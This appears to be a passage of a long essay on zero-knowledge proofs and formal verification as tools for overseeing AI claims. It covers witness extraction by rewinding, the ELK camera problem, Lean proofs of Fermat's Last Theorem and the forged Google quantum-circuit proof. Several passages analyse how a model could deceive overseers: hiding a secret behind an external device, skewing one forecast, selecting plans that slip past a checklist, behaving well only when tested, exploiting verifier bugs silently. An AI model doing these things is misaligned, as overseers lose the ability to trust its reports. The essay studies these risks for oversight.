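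Suppose a company runs a model that holds the secret w = 7. The model won't reveal w but will prove by Schnorr's protocol that it has it. The company saves the model's state after the commitment 9, collects the answer to the challenge 3, restores the state, collects the answer to the challenge 8, and calculates w from the two answers. It doesn't have to find where the model stores the number or get the model to disclose it. The restored model has no memory of the first challenge, so it cannot detect that this is the second. Changing its strategy wouldn't help either, because the extractor works on every prover whose success rate exceeds κ. To keep w from its operator, the model has to stop giving such proofs.

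A zero-knowledge proof of knowledge therefore protects the witness from outsiders but not from the operator. If the employer hosts the model that holds the employee's medical file, a proof does little for the employee. Somebody else, such as the clinic, would have to run the model. The operator's ability to extract the witness is useful when an overseer wants disclosure. If a model proves that it has found a way to break into some software, the company running the model can extract the attack and fix the weakness.

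The company does have to restore everything the prover uses. Guan and colleagues stress that their guarantee fails if a cheating prover has storage outside the saved state, and that the saved state must include the source of its random choices. Extraction has a similar weakness. Suppose the model passes each challenge to a separate security device that holds w, picks r, answers once and then deletes r. Restoring the model does not restore the device. If the device then picks a new r, say 2, its answer to the challenge 8 is 2 + 56 = 58, which reduces to 3. The company calculates (4 − 3)/(3 − 8) = 2, which is wrong because 2^2 is 4, not 13. The prover here consists of both the model and the device, and the company can rewind only the model. The same problem arises if the model relays its answers from another system over the internet.

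This kind of extraction has happened by accident. Each digital signature also uses a fresh random number, and two signatures made with the same number reveal the private key by a similar subtraction. Benadjila and Ebalard recount that in 2010 Sony's code for the PlayStation 3 repeated the number, and outsiders recovered the key Sony used to sign the console's software. Restoring a web server from an old snapshot can also expose its signing key, because the server may then reuse random numbers.

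Some extractors don't need to rewind the prover. The one in *FlashProve-Next* reconstructs the witness from a table of every hash the prover computed and its inputs. An operator that logs those computations has the same table, so making the proof non-interactive doesn't protect the witness from the operator either. Extractors can also help prove other properties. Chiesa and colleagues, for example, use one to show that their protocol is sound when it uses signed oracles, which attach a digital signature to every answer.

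### Protocols that withstand resets

Cryptographers have studied provers that an attacker can restart, because some smart cards can be restarted this way. Cutting a card's power returns it to its starting state, unless it has its own power supply or a secure memory that survives the cut. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, define a protocol as resettable zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim, even when it can restart the prover many times with the same random choices. They observe that all the zero-knowledge protocols known at the time failed this test. In the three-colouring protocol, for instance, a restarted prover reuses its permutation, so the attacker can learn the colouring one edge at a time.

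The remedy is to make the verifier commit to its questions before the prover sends anything. The prover then computes its random choices by applying a pseudorandom function to that commitment. The function's outputs look random to anyone without the key. If an attacker restarts the prover and repeats its commitment, it gets the same boxes but must ask the same questions. If it changes the commitment, it gets boxes whose colouring looks unrelated to the earlier one. Canetti and colleagues proved that every NP statement has a resettable zero-knowledge proof if a standard problem, finding exponents like the w above, is hard.

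These protocols cannot be proofs of knowledge in Bellare and Goldreich's sense, except where w is easy to find anyway. The extractor in that definition works by sending the prover messages and rewinding it. A resetting attacker can do the same, so it can obtain w whenever the extractor can.

*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) solves this problem by giving the extractor the prover's program, which an attacker doesn't have. Instead of opening its commitment, the verifier states its questions and gives a second zero-knowledge argument that these are the questions it committed to. An attacker can't fake this argument, even by restarting the prover. But an extractor with the prover's program can simulate it, and so can ask two different sets of questions about the same boxes. This gives a resettable zero-knowledge argument of knowledge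 for every NP statement, assuming there are hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

For AI systems, the party that can restart the prover corresponds roughly to a customer, and the party that has its program to the operator. A customer who can edit an earlier message and regenerate the reply can partly rewind the model, provided the restored conversation still contains r. Resettable protocols help against such customers but not against the operator, which has the model's weights and surrounding software and so is in the position of the extractor that Barak, Goldreich and colleagues describe. In practice, the operator would probably choose an easier method, such as changing the software so that the model reuses its random choices.

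### Belief, understanding and awareness of a flaw

Someone who asks whether an AI system knows that a bridge is unsafe wants to find out what the system believes, whether it understands the reasons, or whether it has noticed a flaw and kept quiet. The extractor's definition covers none of these. Under it, a program that stores w as a string of digits and uses it only to answer challenges knows w. The definition also counts as knowledge anything the extractor can work out unaided so, as Canetti and colleagues remark, anyone who receives x knows w if w is easy to compute from x. In the small example above, everybody who sees 13 knows 7, because there are only eleven exponents to try.

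Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center posed a problem about tampered cameras that shows how much the two notions can differ. In their main example, a camera films a diamond in a vault that an AI system operates. The system has a predictor, which forecasts the footage each plan would produce, and a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

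Two different reporters would do equally well in this training if all the labels were correct. The direct translator translates the predictor's conclusions about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, but if some of the labels are wrong, the human simulator does better because it reproduces the mistakes. Their answers differ when a plan swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, in a way that no person would notice.

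One could try to turn this into a proof of knowledge. Let x be the claim that the diamond is in the vault, let w be a report with supporting evidence, and let R(x, w) hold if a careful person who has seen the footage accepts the report. Like a relation that accepts any reassuring footage, this one accepts false reports that look true. An extractor applied to the human simulator would return a report that satisfies R, as the definition requires, but the report could be false. To rule this out, R would have to accept only reports that match the state of the vault, and nobody knows how to write such a relation.

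Rewinding does not solve the problem. An operator could save the reporter's state and ask it a hundred questions separately, so that no answer could depend on the others. This might catch a system that improvises its lies, but the human simulator bases every answer on the same coherent beliefs, those of a person fooled by the video. In Schnorr's protocol, two answers determine w because each must satisfy an equation that contains h, but no comparable equation ties the reporter's answers to the vault.

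The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers another test, which would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state only as a source of random numbers, to choose which of the situations that would look right on camera to describe. Its answers vary as much as the test requires but need not be true.

Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of the knowledge they are looking for and don't expect one before somebody solves the problem. Their informal signs of it concern what happens inside the model. For example, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track whether the camera has been tampered with, and that feature should improve the model's predictions. They leave the final decision to human judgment. The extractor-based definition, by contrast, depends only on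 what one can extract from the machine.

There is some evidence that language models have latent knowledge of this kind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that their internal activity contains patterns related to the truth of a statement. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained secrets into models and then recovered them with methods that use only the models' inputs and outputs. But because they had planted the secrets themselves, they could compare each guess with the right answer, so in effect they had a relation. They also warn that each secret came from a single round of additional training, and that secrets may arise differently in models with a more complicated history. Their success is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that such methods would work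 for the vault, where nobody has the right answer to compare with.

### A valid witness without an explanation

The two notions also differ when a model produces a witness that it cannot explain. Suppose someone asks a model whether 1,013,883,390,263,903 has a factor ending in 7, and it immediately replies 30,984,517. When asked how it found the number, it describes a method that does not work. By Bellare and Goldreich's definition, the model knows the witness, because the extractor can simply read it from the reply. An overseer who cares only about this claim should accept it despite the bad explanation, since anyone can check the factor by division.

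Usually, though, the overseer also cares how the model got the factors. Suppose the number is much longer and is a bank's public key. The factors could have come from a leaked file, from a fault in the software that generated the key, or from a new and faster method of factoring. The bank would have to replace one key in the first case, every key from that software in the second, and its whole method of encryption in the third. All three produce the same w, so R cannot distinguish between them. Requiring the model to supply a program that outputs the factors would not help, because a one-line program can print them. The bank could instead ask for a program that factors new keys chosen by the bank. That would be evidence that the model has a general method, which is a different claim and needs a different check.

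The formal proof that a program never deletes a customer's records raises a similar difficulty. If the proof is 40,000 lines long and the model cannot summarise it, the company can still rely on the checked result, but the proof may not show engineers which parts of the program they can safely change. The model may also have noticed that the rule leaves out the backups. Extraction would give the company only the proof. To learn about the backups, the company would have to ask the model what it thinks is wrong with the rule, and the company has no relation with which to check the answer.

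## Which claims by an AI have a formal relation

These proofs all require a relation R that a computer can evaluate. Whether an overseer has one depends on what the AI system is claiming. Mathematical theorems are the best case, and in 2026 AI systems proved a great many of them.

### Mathematical theorems

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks whether each proof establishes its theorem. The statement x is the formal theorem, the witness w is the proof, and R(x, w) holds if the kernel accepts w as a proof of x. AxiomProver, an AI system from the company Axiom Math, writes x and w to separate files, problem.lean and solution.lean, as Ono and Zhang explain in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026).

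Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap about two months into the checking. The corrected proof of 1995 was 129 pages long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote a proof in Lean in 11 days in August 2026. The Lean proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem, though the agents built on Mathlib and two other existing projects.

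*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that passing the kernel is enough to establish the statement, so nobody has to read the 13 million lines. But the verifier needs a large computer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof, recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that an ordinary machine quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard could compile the code only after borrowing from Anthropic a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

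In practice R has to require more than acceptance by the kernel, because a Lean file can add axioms or leave steps unproved. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved steps. Two external programs also checked it, and one confirmed that the theorem matches the version in Mathlib. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that used a bug in Lean's handling of text to look valid, but a list of its axioms showed one that should not have been there. The kernel can have bugs too. Lean's release notes (2026) describe one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted.

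Anthropic published w, and a mathematician would rarely want anything else. But someone might want to hide a Lean proof about a secret program, because the proof could reveal parts of the code. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built zkPi (2024) for such cases. It produces a short zero-knowledge argument that the prover has a valid Lean proof. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, it succeeded on 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is presumably far too large for zkPi. If a later system could handle a proof of that size, the main benefit might be that the argument is short, not that it keeps the proof secret, since mathematicians could check the result without a machine like the one Buzzard needed.

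### The formal statement and the intended one

The kernel checks w against x, but it can't check whether x matches what somebody meant. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon find the mistake, because a false statement has no proof.

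A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the theorem were formalized as "for all positive integers a, b and c, the equation a^n + b^n = c^n fails for some integer n greater than 2", with "some" in place of "every". This is easy to prove. If a^3 + b^3 = c^3, then c is larger than both a and b. Multiplying by c gives c^4 = ca^3 + cb^3, which is more than a^4 + b^4, so the equation fails for n = 4. The kernel would accept this proof. A reader who overlooked the wrong word might think that an AI system had found the short proof that Fermat claimed to have.

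How much people need to read therefore depends on the statement, not the length of the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they need to read one line about whole numbers and powers. A wrong definition somewhere in the 13 million lines would not invalidate the result, because the kernel checks that the whole chain of reasoning leads to that line. Claude's agents checked one another's intermediate statements and caught several false ones early, but this only saved them from trying to prove those statements.

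The classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, requires far more reading. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list, and Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of it in October 2026. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom Math's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some errors, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But the proof would not reveal an error that made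 the list too long. For example, if a faulty definition fit every group, the theorem would be trivial.

Sometimes only specialists can tell whether the statement is right. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that a version of this theory exists in the exact mathematical sense. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe how they examined the proof as a committee of five outside experts before making it public. They relied on the computer to check that the proof was valid. The hard question, they write, was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

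The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The kernel had correctly accepted w as a proof of x, but x was not quite the claim OpenAI had announced. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. This settled the matter only because the committee's members know the subject well enough to judge that the tests were sufficient. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on, which proof checkers do not check.

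Such mismatches are fairly common. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that October, and Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, so readers would be misled only if they assumed that having Lean code meant a computer had checked the main result.

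A mismatch can also be harmless. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve every case of a standard logic problem with n variables much faster than an exponential search. OpenAI's disproof is a faster algorithm. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the exponent in the algorithm's running time contains a factor of log log n in the paper and the square of that factor in the Lean version. The computer has therefore checked a weaker result than the one in the paper, but either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis.

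AI systems can help with the comparison. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which reports that a model solved nine open conjectures, had one model translate each Lean statement back into literal English, with instructions to keep any errors. A second model then compared the translation with the original conjecture and listed differences, such as a missing condition or a "some" in place of an "every". This could catch the weakened version of Fermat's Last Theorem above, but the second model's verdict has no guarantee like the kernel's. A later section covers learned checkers of this kind. The paper also notes that Mathlib still lacks many concepts from geometry, such as mean-curvature flow. Somebody has to define such a concept before anyone can state a formal claim about it, and readers then have to trust the new definition as well.

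### Programs

Claims about programs, such as the earlier one that a program never deletes a customer's records, have the same structure. The statement x includes a formal specification of what the code should do, and R can again be a proof checker such as Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that engineers have used such tools to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. The proofs used to take experts a great deal of time. With AI systems they now take much less, so writing the specification is a larger share of the work.

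Compression software shows how a specification can fall short. A natural requirement is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement. One can add that the compressed file must be smaller, but no program can meet both requirements for every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Someone would have to specify which files should shrink and by how much, and the users may never have thought about that.

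Even a sensible specification leaves things out. An AI system rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved its version correct for every input. A tester later found two bugs in the software, neither of which made any of the proved theorems false. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run.

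Specifications for programs are also harder to get right than statements of famous theorems. Mathematicians had centuries to agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem says, whereas a new program usually needs a new specification, and customers often discover what they want only after using a first version. A theorem that is weaker than intended is still true and may still be useful, but a program that meets a weak specification can do any damage the specification doesn't rule out.

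### Records of computation

A company that sells access to a large language model could save money by secretly answering some requests with a smaller one. To rule this out, the company can publish a commitment C to the large model's weights and then prove that this model produced each answer. The statement x consists of C, the customer's request and the answer. The witness w consists of the weights and the random string that opens the commitment. R(x, w) holds if C opens to those weights and running the model with them on the request gives the answer. If the model chooses its words partly at random, x also has to fix the random numbers.

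Nobody disputes what this relation should be, because the model is itself a program. The difficulty is the time it takes to produce a proof. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Qu and colleagues' zkGPT (2025) proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Without a proof, one run of either model takes a few seconds at most. The 2026 system FlashProve-Next is also meant to prove model runs.

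Proving that a company trained a model as it says it did takes much longer. Here x contains the training program and commitments to the data and the finished weights, w contains the data and the weights themselves, and R checks that running the program on the data produces the weights. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built Kaizen, a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Verifying the proof takes only about an eighth of a second, however many steps there are.

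In an audit, the relation contains a test of the model or its data. With ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, a company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send a program, such as one that searches the data for a certain copyrighted picture, and the company returns the output with a proof that the program was run correctly. OATH does something similar for the fairness of a model's decisions. Chiesa and colleagues conclude from these systems that an audit can be private and verifiable if someone can specify it as an ordinary computation.

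Whether someone can write a formal relation for a claim depends on the property it describes. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026) lists properties of a model that an AI company's client may want to verify, including accuracy, robustness, fairness, safety and compliance with regulations. Accuracy on a benchmark is easy to specify, because a program can run the model on the test questions and count the correct answers. Fairness is harder to specify, because the paper describes it as the absence of "undue bias", and a program cannot check for that until someone defines "undue" numerically.

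Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a bank for loans, and the bank lends to 600 of each. An audit that compares overall approval rates would find no bias. Now suppose that 600 of the men and 800 of the women would have repaid a loan, and that the bank lent only to people who would have repaid. It then turned away 200 reliable women and no reliable men, so an audit that compares approval rates among reliable applicants would find a serious bias. A zero-knowledge proof can certify either result, but it cannot settle which comparison should matter to the law or the public.

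As in the example of the weld, these proofs establish which computation took place, not that its answer is true. They are still useful to an overseer who has other evidence about the model. If an auditor has tested the committed weights and found that they correctly answer 94% of questions about bridges, a proof of inference shows that today's answer came from the same model. The overseer can then rely on the 94% figure as far as the test questions resemble today's question, but cannot tell whether this answer is one of the wrong ones.

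### Forecasts, advice, safety and aims

For many of the claims that overseers care about most, there is no agreed formal relation. Suppose an AI system estimates that a supplier has a 60% chance of going bankrupt by the end of 2027. At the time of the forecast, no document could serve as a witness that 60% is correct. In 2028 there will be a public record of whether the supplier went bankrupt, but either outcome is compatible with 30%, 60% or 90%.

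The obvious substitute is a claim about the system's track record. The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast as (p − o)^2, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The claim "my average score over my last 500 forecasts is below 0.15" has a formal relation. The witness is a log of the forecasts and outcomes, and R recomputes the average. A low average is evidence of the system's general ability, but only weak evidence that it is being honest about the supplier. If it believes the probability of bankruptcy is 60% but says 5%, and the supplier does go bankrupt, it scores 0.90 on this question instead of the 0.16 it would have scored by reporting its belief. This raises its average over 500 questions by only 0.0015, so a system could keep an excellent record while misleading people about the one forecast that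 matters to it.

Strategic advice is also hard to check because the overseer never sees the alternative. If a company follows advice to enter the Brazilian market this year, it won't find out how it would have done by waiting. The AI system could offer a simulation in which entering now earns more in 9,000 of 10,000 runs. This claim has a formal relation, since anyone can rerun the simulation, and a zero-knowledge proof could keep the company's sales figures private. But the result depends on assumptions about exchange rates and competitors, and if the AI system chose them, it may have picked ones that favour its advice. The company must also decide for itself how much it cares about profit compared with, say, keeping its present staff.

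A claim that a plan is safe covers everything that might happen when people carry it out. In a narrow setting, one can state part of the claim formally, for example that a robot arm never moves faster than 25 centimetres a second while its sensors detect a person within a metre. An AI system might well be able to prove this, but the arm could still drop what it is carrying, or its sensors could miss a child. The overseer could ask safety engineers whether the plan is acceptable, but consulting people raises different problems, which are discussed in the section on human judgment and experiment.

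A model's account of its own aims is perhaps the hardest case. If a model says it wants only to help its users, one could treat its weights as the witness, but R would then have to be a procedure that works out a model's aims from its weights, and nobody has one. An audit could usefully establish that the model behaved well in 1,000 test scenarios, but a model with other aims could also pass by recognising the tests and behaving well only in them.

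### Whether an approximation is enough

One could reply that all formal statements are approximations, including those in physics and engineering, and that overseers should formalise as much of a claim as they can and improve the formal version over time. This reply has considerable merit. The robot arm's speed limit prevents some injuries, though not all, and the Yang–Mills committee improved an inadequate formal statement until it was satisfied.

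The committee could do this because specialists broadly agree on what makes something a Yang–Mills theory, so they could see what the first version lacked. In general, an overseer who has checked an approximation still needs a premise that connects it to the original claim, such as "if the arm obeys this speed limit, the plan is safe". This premise has no formal relation either. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the premise is that one line of Lean means what it appears to mean, which a mathematician can confirm in a minute. For the robot, the premise may be almost as hard to establish as the safety of the plan. An approximation helps to the extent that the remaining premise is easier to judge than the original claim.

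An approximation that is accurate for typical cases can also fail when an AI system looks for its weak points. Suppose a checklist accepts every safe plan and 1% of unsafe ones, and that half of the plans people normally submit are safe. Then about 99% of the plans that pass are safe. But an AI system that wants an unsafe plan approved can privately test unsafe plans against the checklist until one passes, which takes about 100 attempts on average, and submit only that one. The overseer sees a plan that meets every item on the list but can't apply the 99% figure to it, because that figure holds only when nobody has selected plans for passing.

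## A verification program with errors: Google's hidden quantum circuits

A verification predicate is software, and a prover can exploit errors in it much as it can exploit gaps in a checklist. The clearest example so far comes from 2026, when researchers at Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a scientific result without revealing how they had achieved it. The provers were people, not an AI system, but their readers were in the same position as an overseer.

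In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated what a quantum computer would need to break the 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. The best earlier comparable design needed about twice as many qubits as theirs and more than twice as many of the most resource-intensive operations. The team withheld its designs because attackers might one day use them. According to the blog post *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had never before seen anyone announce a new mathematical result by zero-knowledge proof.

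### The statement, the witness and the predicate

Elliptic-curve keys work like the exponents in Schnorr's protocol, except that one adds points on a curve instead of multiplying numbers. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the sum of k copies of a fixed point. Unlike an ordinary computer, a large quantum computer could work back from the public key to k, using Shor's algorithm. Most of the computation consists of adding points, so Google's secret was an efficient circuit for one such addition.

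A quantum circuit is a list of operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The operation that takes the most resources here is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The number of qubits determines how large the computer must be, and the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long the attack takes.

Google proved statements about two circuits, one designed to save qubits and the other to save gates. For the low-qubit circuit, the statement x is that the prover has a circuit that adds points correctly on 9,024 test inputs and uses at most 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total. The statement also includes a hash of the circuit. The witness w is the circuit. The predicate R is a program that simulates w on the test inputs, compares the results with the correct sums, counts the qubits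 and gates, and accepts if w passes every test and stays within the limits.

An ordinary computer usually cannot simulate a large quantum circuit, but Google's circuits use only operations that are easy to simulate on a single definite input. A quantum computer would run the same circuit on a superposition of a vast number of inputs.

R feeds the circuit w into a hash function and uses the random-looking output to generate points as test inputs. The hash function takes the place of the verifier in the three-colouring protocol, who names an edge only after the prover has locked the boxes. A prover that changes its circuit gets new tests, so it cannot design the circuit around tests it already knows. A circuit that gave wrong sums for more than 1% of inputs would pass 9,024 random tests with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. Shor's algorithm tolerates a smaller share of errors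 with little harm.

### How a zero-knowledge virtual machine works

Readers cannot run R because they don't have w. Google therefore used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system for proving that a known program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes their sum. If the sum is 5, the proof shows that the prover ran it on two numbers that add up to 5, but doesn't reveal whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

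For Google's circuits, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A compiler turns R into instructions for a simple processor.
2. The prover runs the instructions on w and records the processor's state after each step.
3. The system expresses the rules of the processor as equations. If an instruction adds two numbers, for example, the next state must contain their sum.
4. The prover produces a proof that the recorded states satisfy all the equations. The run takes billions of steps, so it proves them in batches of about four million, then combines the proofs of the batches into one.
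5. A final step wraps this proof in another, which is very short and hides w.

The verifier receives the final proof, the hash of the circuit, the limits on its size and a key that identifies the compiled program. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked how anyone could know that the hash belonged to the circuit Google described. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who designed the circuits, replied that the proof covers this too, because R computes the hash from the same circuit that it tests. Strictly speaking, the proof is what cryptographers call an argument. Its soundness depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. A later section discusses this problem.

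### From one addition to the whole attack

Google's headline figures are much larger than those in the proof because they describe the whole attack. If the attack handled one bit at a time, it would need 512 point additions. Handling 16 bits at a time reduces this to 32, and known shortcuts remove another four. Each of the remaining 28 additions needs an extra 3 × 2^16 = 196,608 Toffoli gates to look up points in a table, and the attack needs 16 more qubits. For the low-qubit circuit, this gives

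28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates.

| | Low-qubit circuit | Low-gate circuit |
|---|---|---|
| One addition, as proved | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates |
| Whole attack, as calculated | 1,191 qubits, 81 million gates | 1,441 qubits, 64 million gates |
| Google's headline limits | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

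Some accounts give slightly different numbers. PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), for instance, puts the low-qubit circuit at about 2.6 million gates, but the limit in the proof is 2.7 million.

The proof does not cover the step from one addition to 28. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* calls this step reasonable because it relies on well-established techniques, but notes that the proof would not catch a mistake in it. The paper also says little about how errors build up over the 28 additions. If each addition were wrong for 1% of inputs and the errors simply added up, the attack would fail about 28% of the time, so it would still threaten key owners.

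The proof doesn't cover the hardware estimates either. Babbush and colleagues calculate that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, assuming an error rate of one in a thousand, which nobody has achieved on a machine of that size. They also assume that each Toffoli gate takes 15 microseconds. At that speed, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes, and doing half the work before the target's public key appears reduces the wait to about 9 minutes. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to intercept a payment. Readers had to judge this claim, probably the most alarming in the paper, by ordinary scientific argument.

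### A proof of a false claim

On 17 April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits, a security company, published a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's. It passed Google's original verification, which was supposed to show that Ryan had a circuit for point addition with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. No such circuit can exist, because adding points involves multiplying numbers held in qubits, and the permitted operations other than Toffoli gates cannot do that.

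Ryan had found errors in R. One let a circuit use Toffoli gates that R didn't count, and another let it erase information in a way that quantum computing doesn't allow. Ryan's file still had to add points correctly, because R checked the sums. The file actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as Google's low-qubit circuit, and no quantum computer could have run it.

The cryptography worked as intended. The virtual machine correctly proved that R had accepted Ryan's file, so the file was formally a valid witness. But R accepted pairs (x, w) that its authors had meant to exclude. Soundness protects the verifier only against statements that are false according to R as programmed. The figure of 2^−130 assumes that R does what its authors intended, and the chance that a new program of this complexity contains a serious error is many orders of magnitude higher.

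R was public, and leading experts in quantum computing and cryptography helped write it. Symbolic Software's review, written before the forgery, carefully listed what the proof left open but accepted that Google had proven it had a circuit within the stated limits. The proof did not establish this at the time, because anyone who had found the errors could have produced a similar proof without having such a circuit. Google's reputation gave readers a good reason to believe the claim anyway, but a zero-knowledge proof should make such trust unnecessary.

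If Ryan had claimed a record by publishing the circuit, the deception would probably have failed quickly. Other researchers would have run the file on their own simulators, without having to read all 8.3 million operations, and the simulators would probably have rejected it or reported about 6 million Toffoli gates. With w hidden, everyone depends on the same program, so an error in it affects every reader. Trail of Bits describes the proof as cryptographically indistinguishable from one based on a real improvement.

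The secrecy may also have made errors more likely. Ryan thinks Google turned off some of the programming language's safety checks to save money, because every instruction run in the virtual machine makes the proof more expensive to produce. Programmers have much less reason to turn off such checks in an ordinary test program.

Publishing R helped expose its errors. Ryan says Trail of Bits could find them only because Google's code was well documented, and Google had already fixed them when Trail of Bits announced the forgery. Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version on 15 April, according to the publication record. The same two circuits passed the corrected program, and Trail of Bits agrees that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. Still, the repair removed only the errors that people had found. An AI system good at finding software flaws could look for others, and might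 not announce them as Ryan did.

### How others found the circuits

The circuits themselves stayed secret for about two months. On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a full design with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates for one addition. A second version used 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million gates. Compared with Google's circuits, these need about 1.5% more qubits but fewer gates. (Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, says that Google's algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but Gidney describes Schrottenloher as the first to match it.)

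Google had in effect published the main idea already. The most demanding part of a point addition is multiplying two numbers in place, which normally requires a lot of temporary memory. A paper by Google researchers on a different quantum algorithm had explained how to save much of that memory by recording the steps of a calculation in compact form and replaying them later. Gidney admits in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team knew anyone could work out the idea from its earlier papers.

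Improvements then came quickly. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to reduce the product of a circuit's qubit and Toffoli gate counts. By 26 July, the best circuit's product was less than half of Google's. That circuit solved a slightly easier version of the task. A version adapted to the full attack used 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, both below Google's figures, although the two teams count qubits and gates somewhat differently. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reported an open circuit with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's limit on gates. That month, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) also used language models to find a new design for modular inversion,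 the most demanding step in point addition.

It is unclear whether AI agents would have uncovered Google's idea on their own. Long and colleagues found no sign that any agent in the contest had applied the record-and-replay method to elliptic curves before Schrottenloher published it. But the contest had started only days earlier, and once the method was public, agents quickly implemented and refined it.

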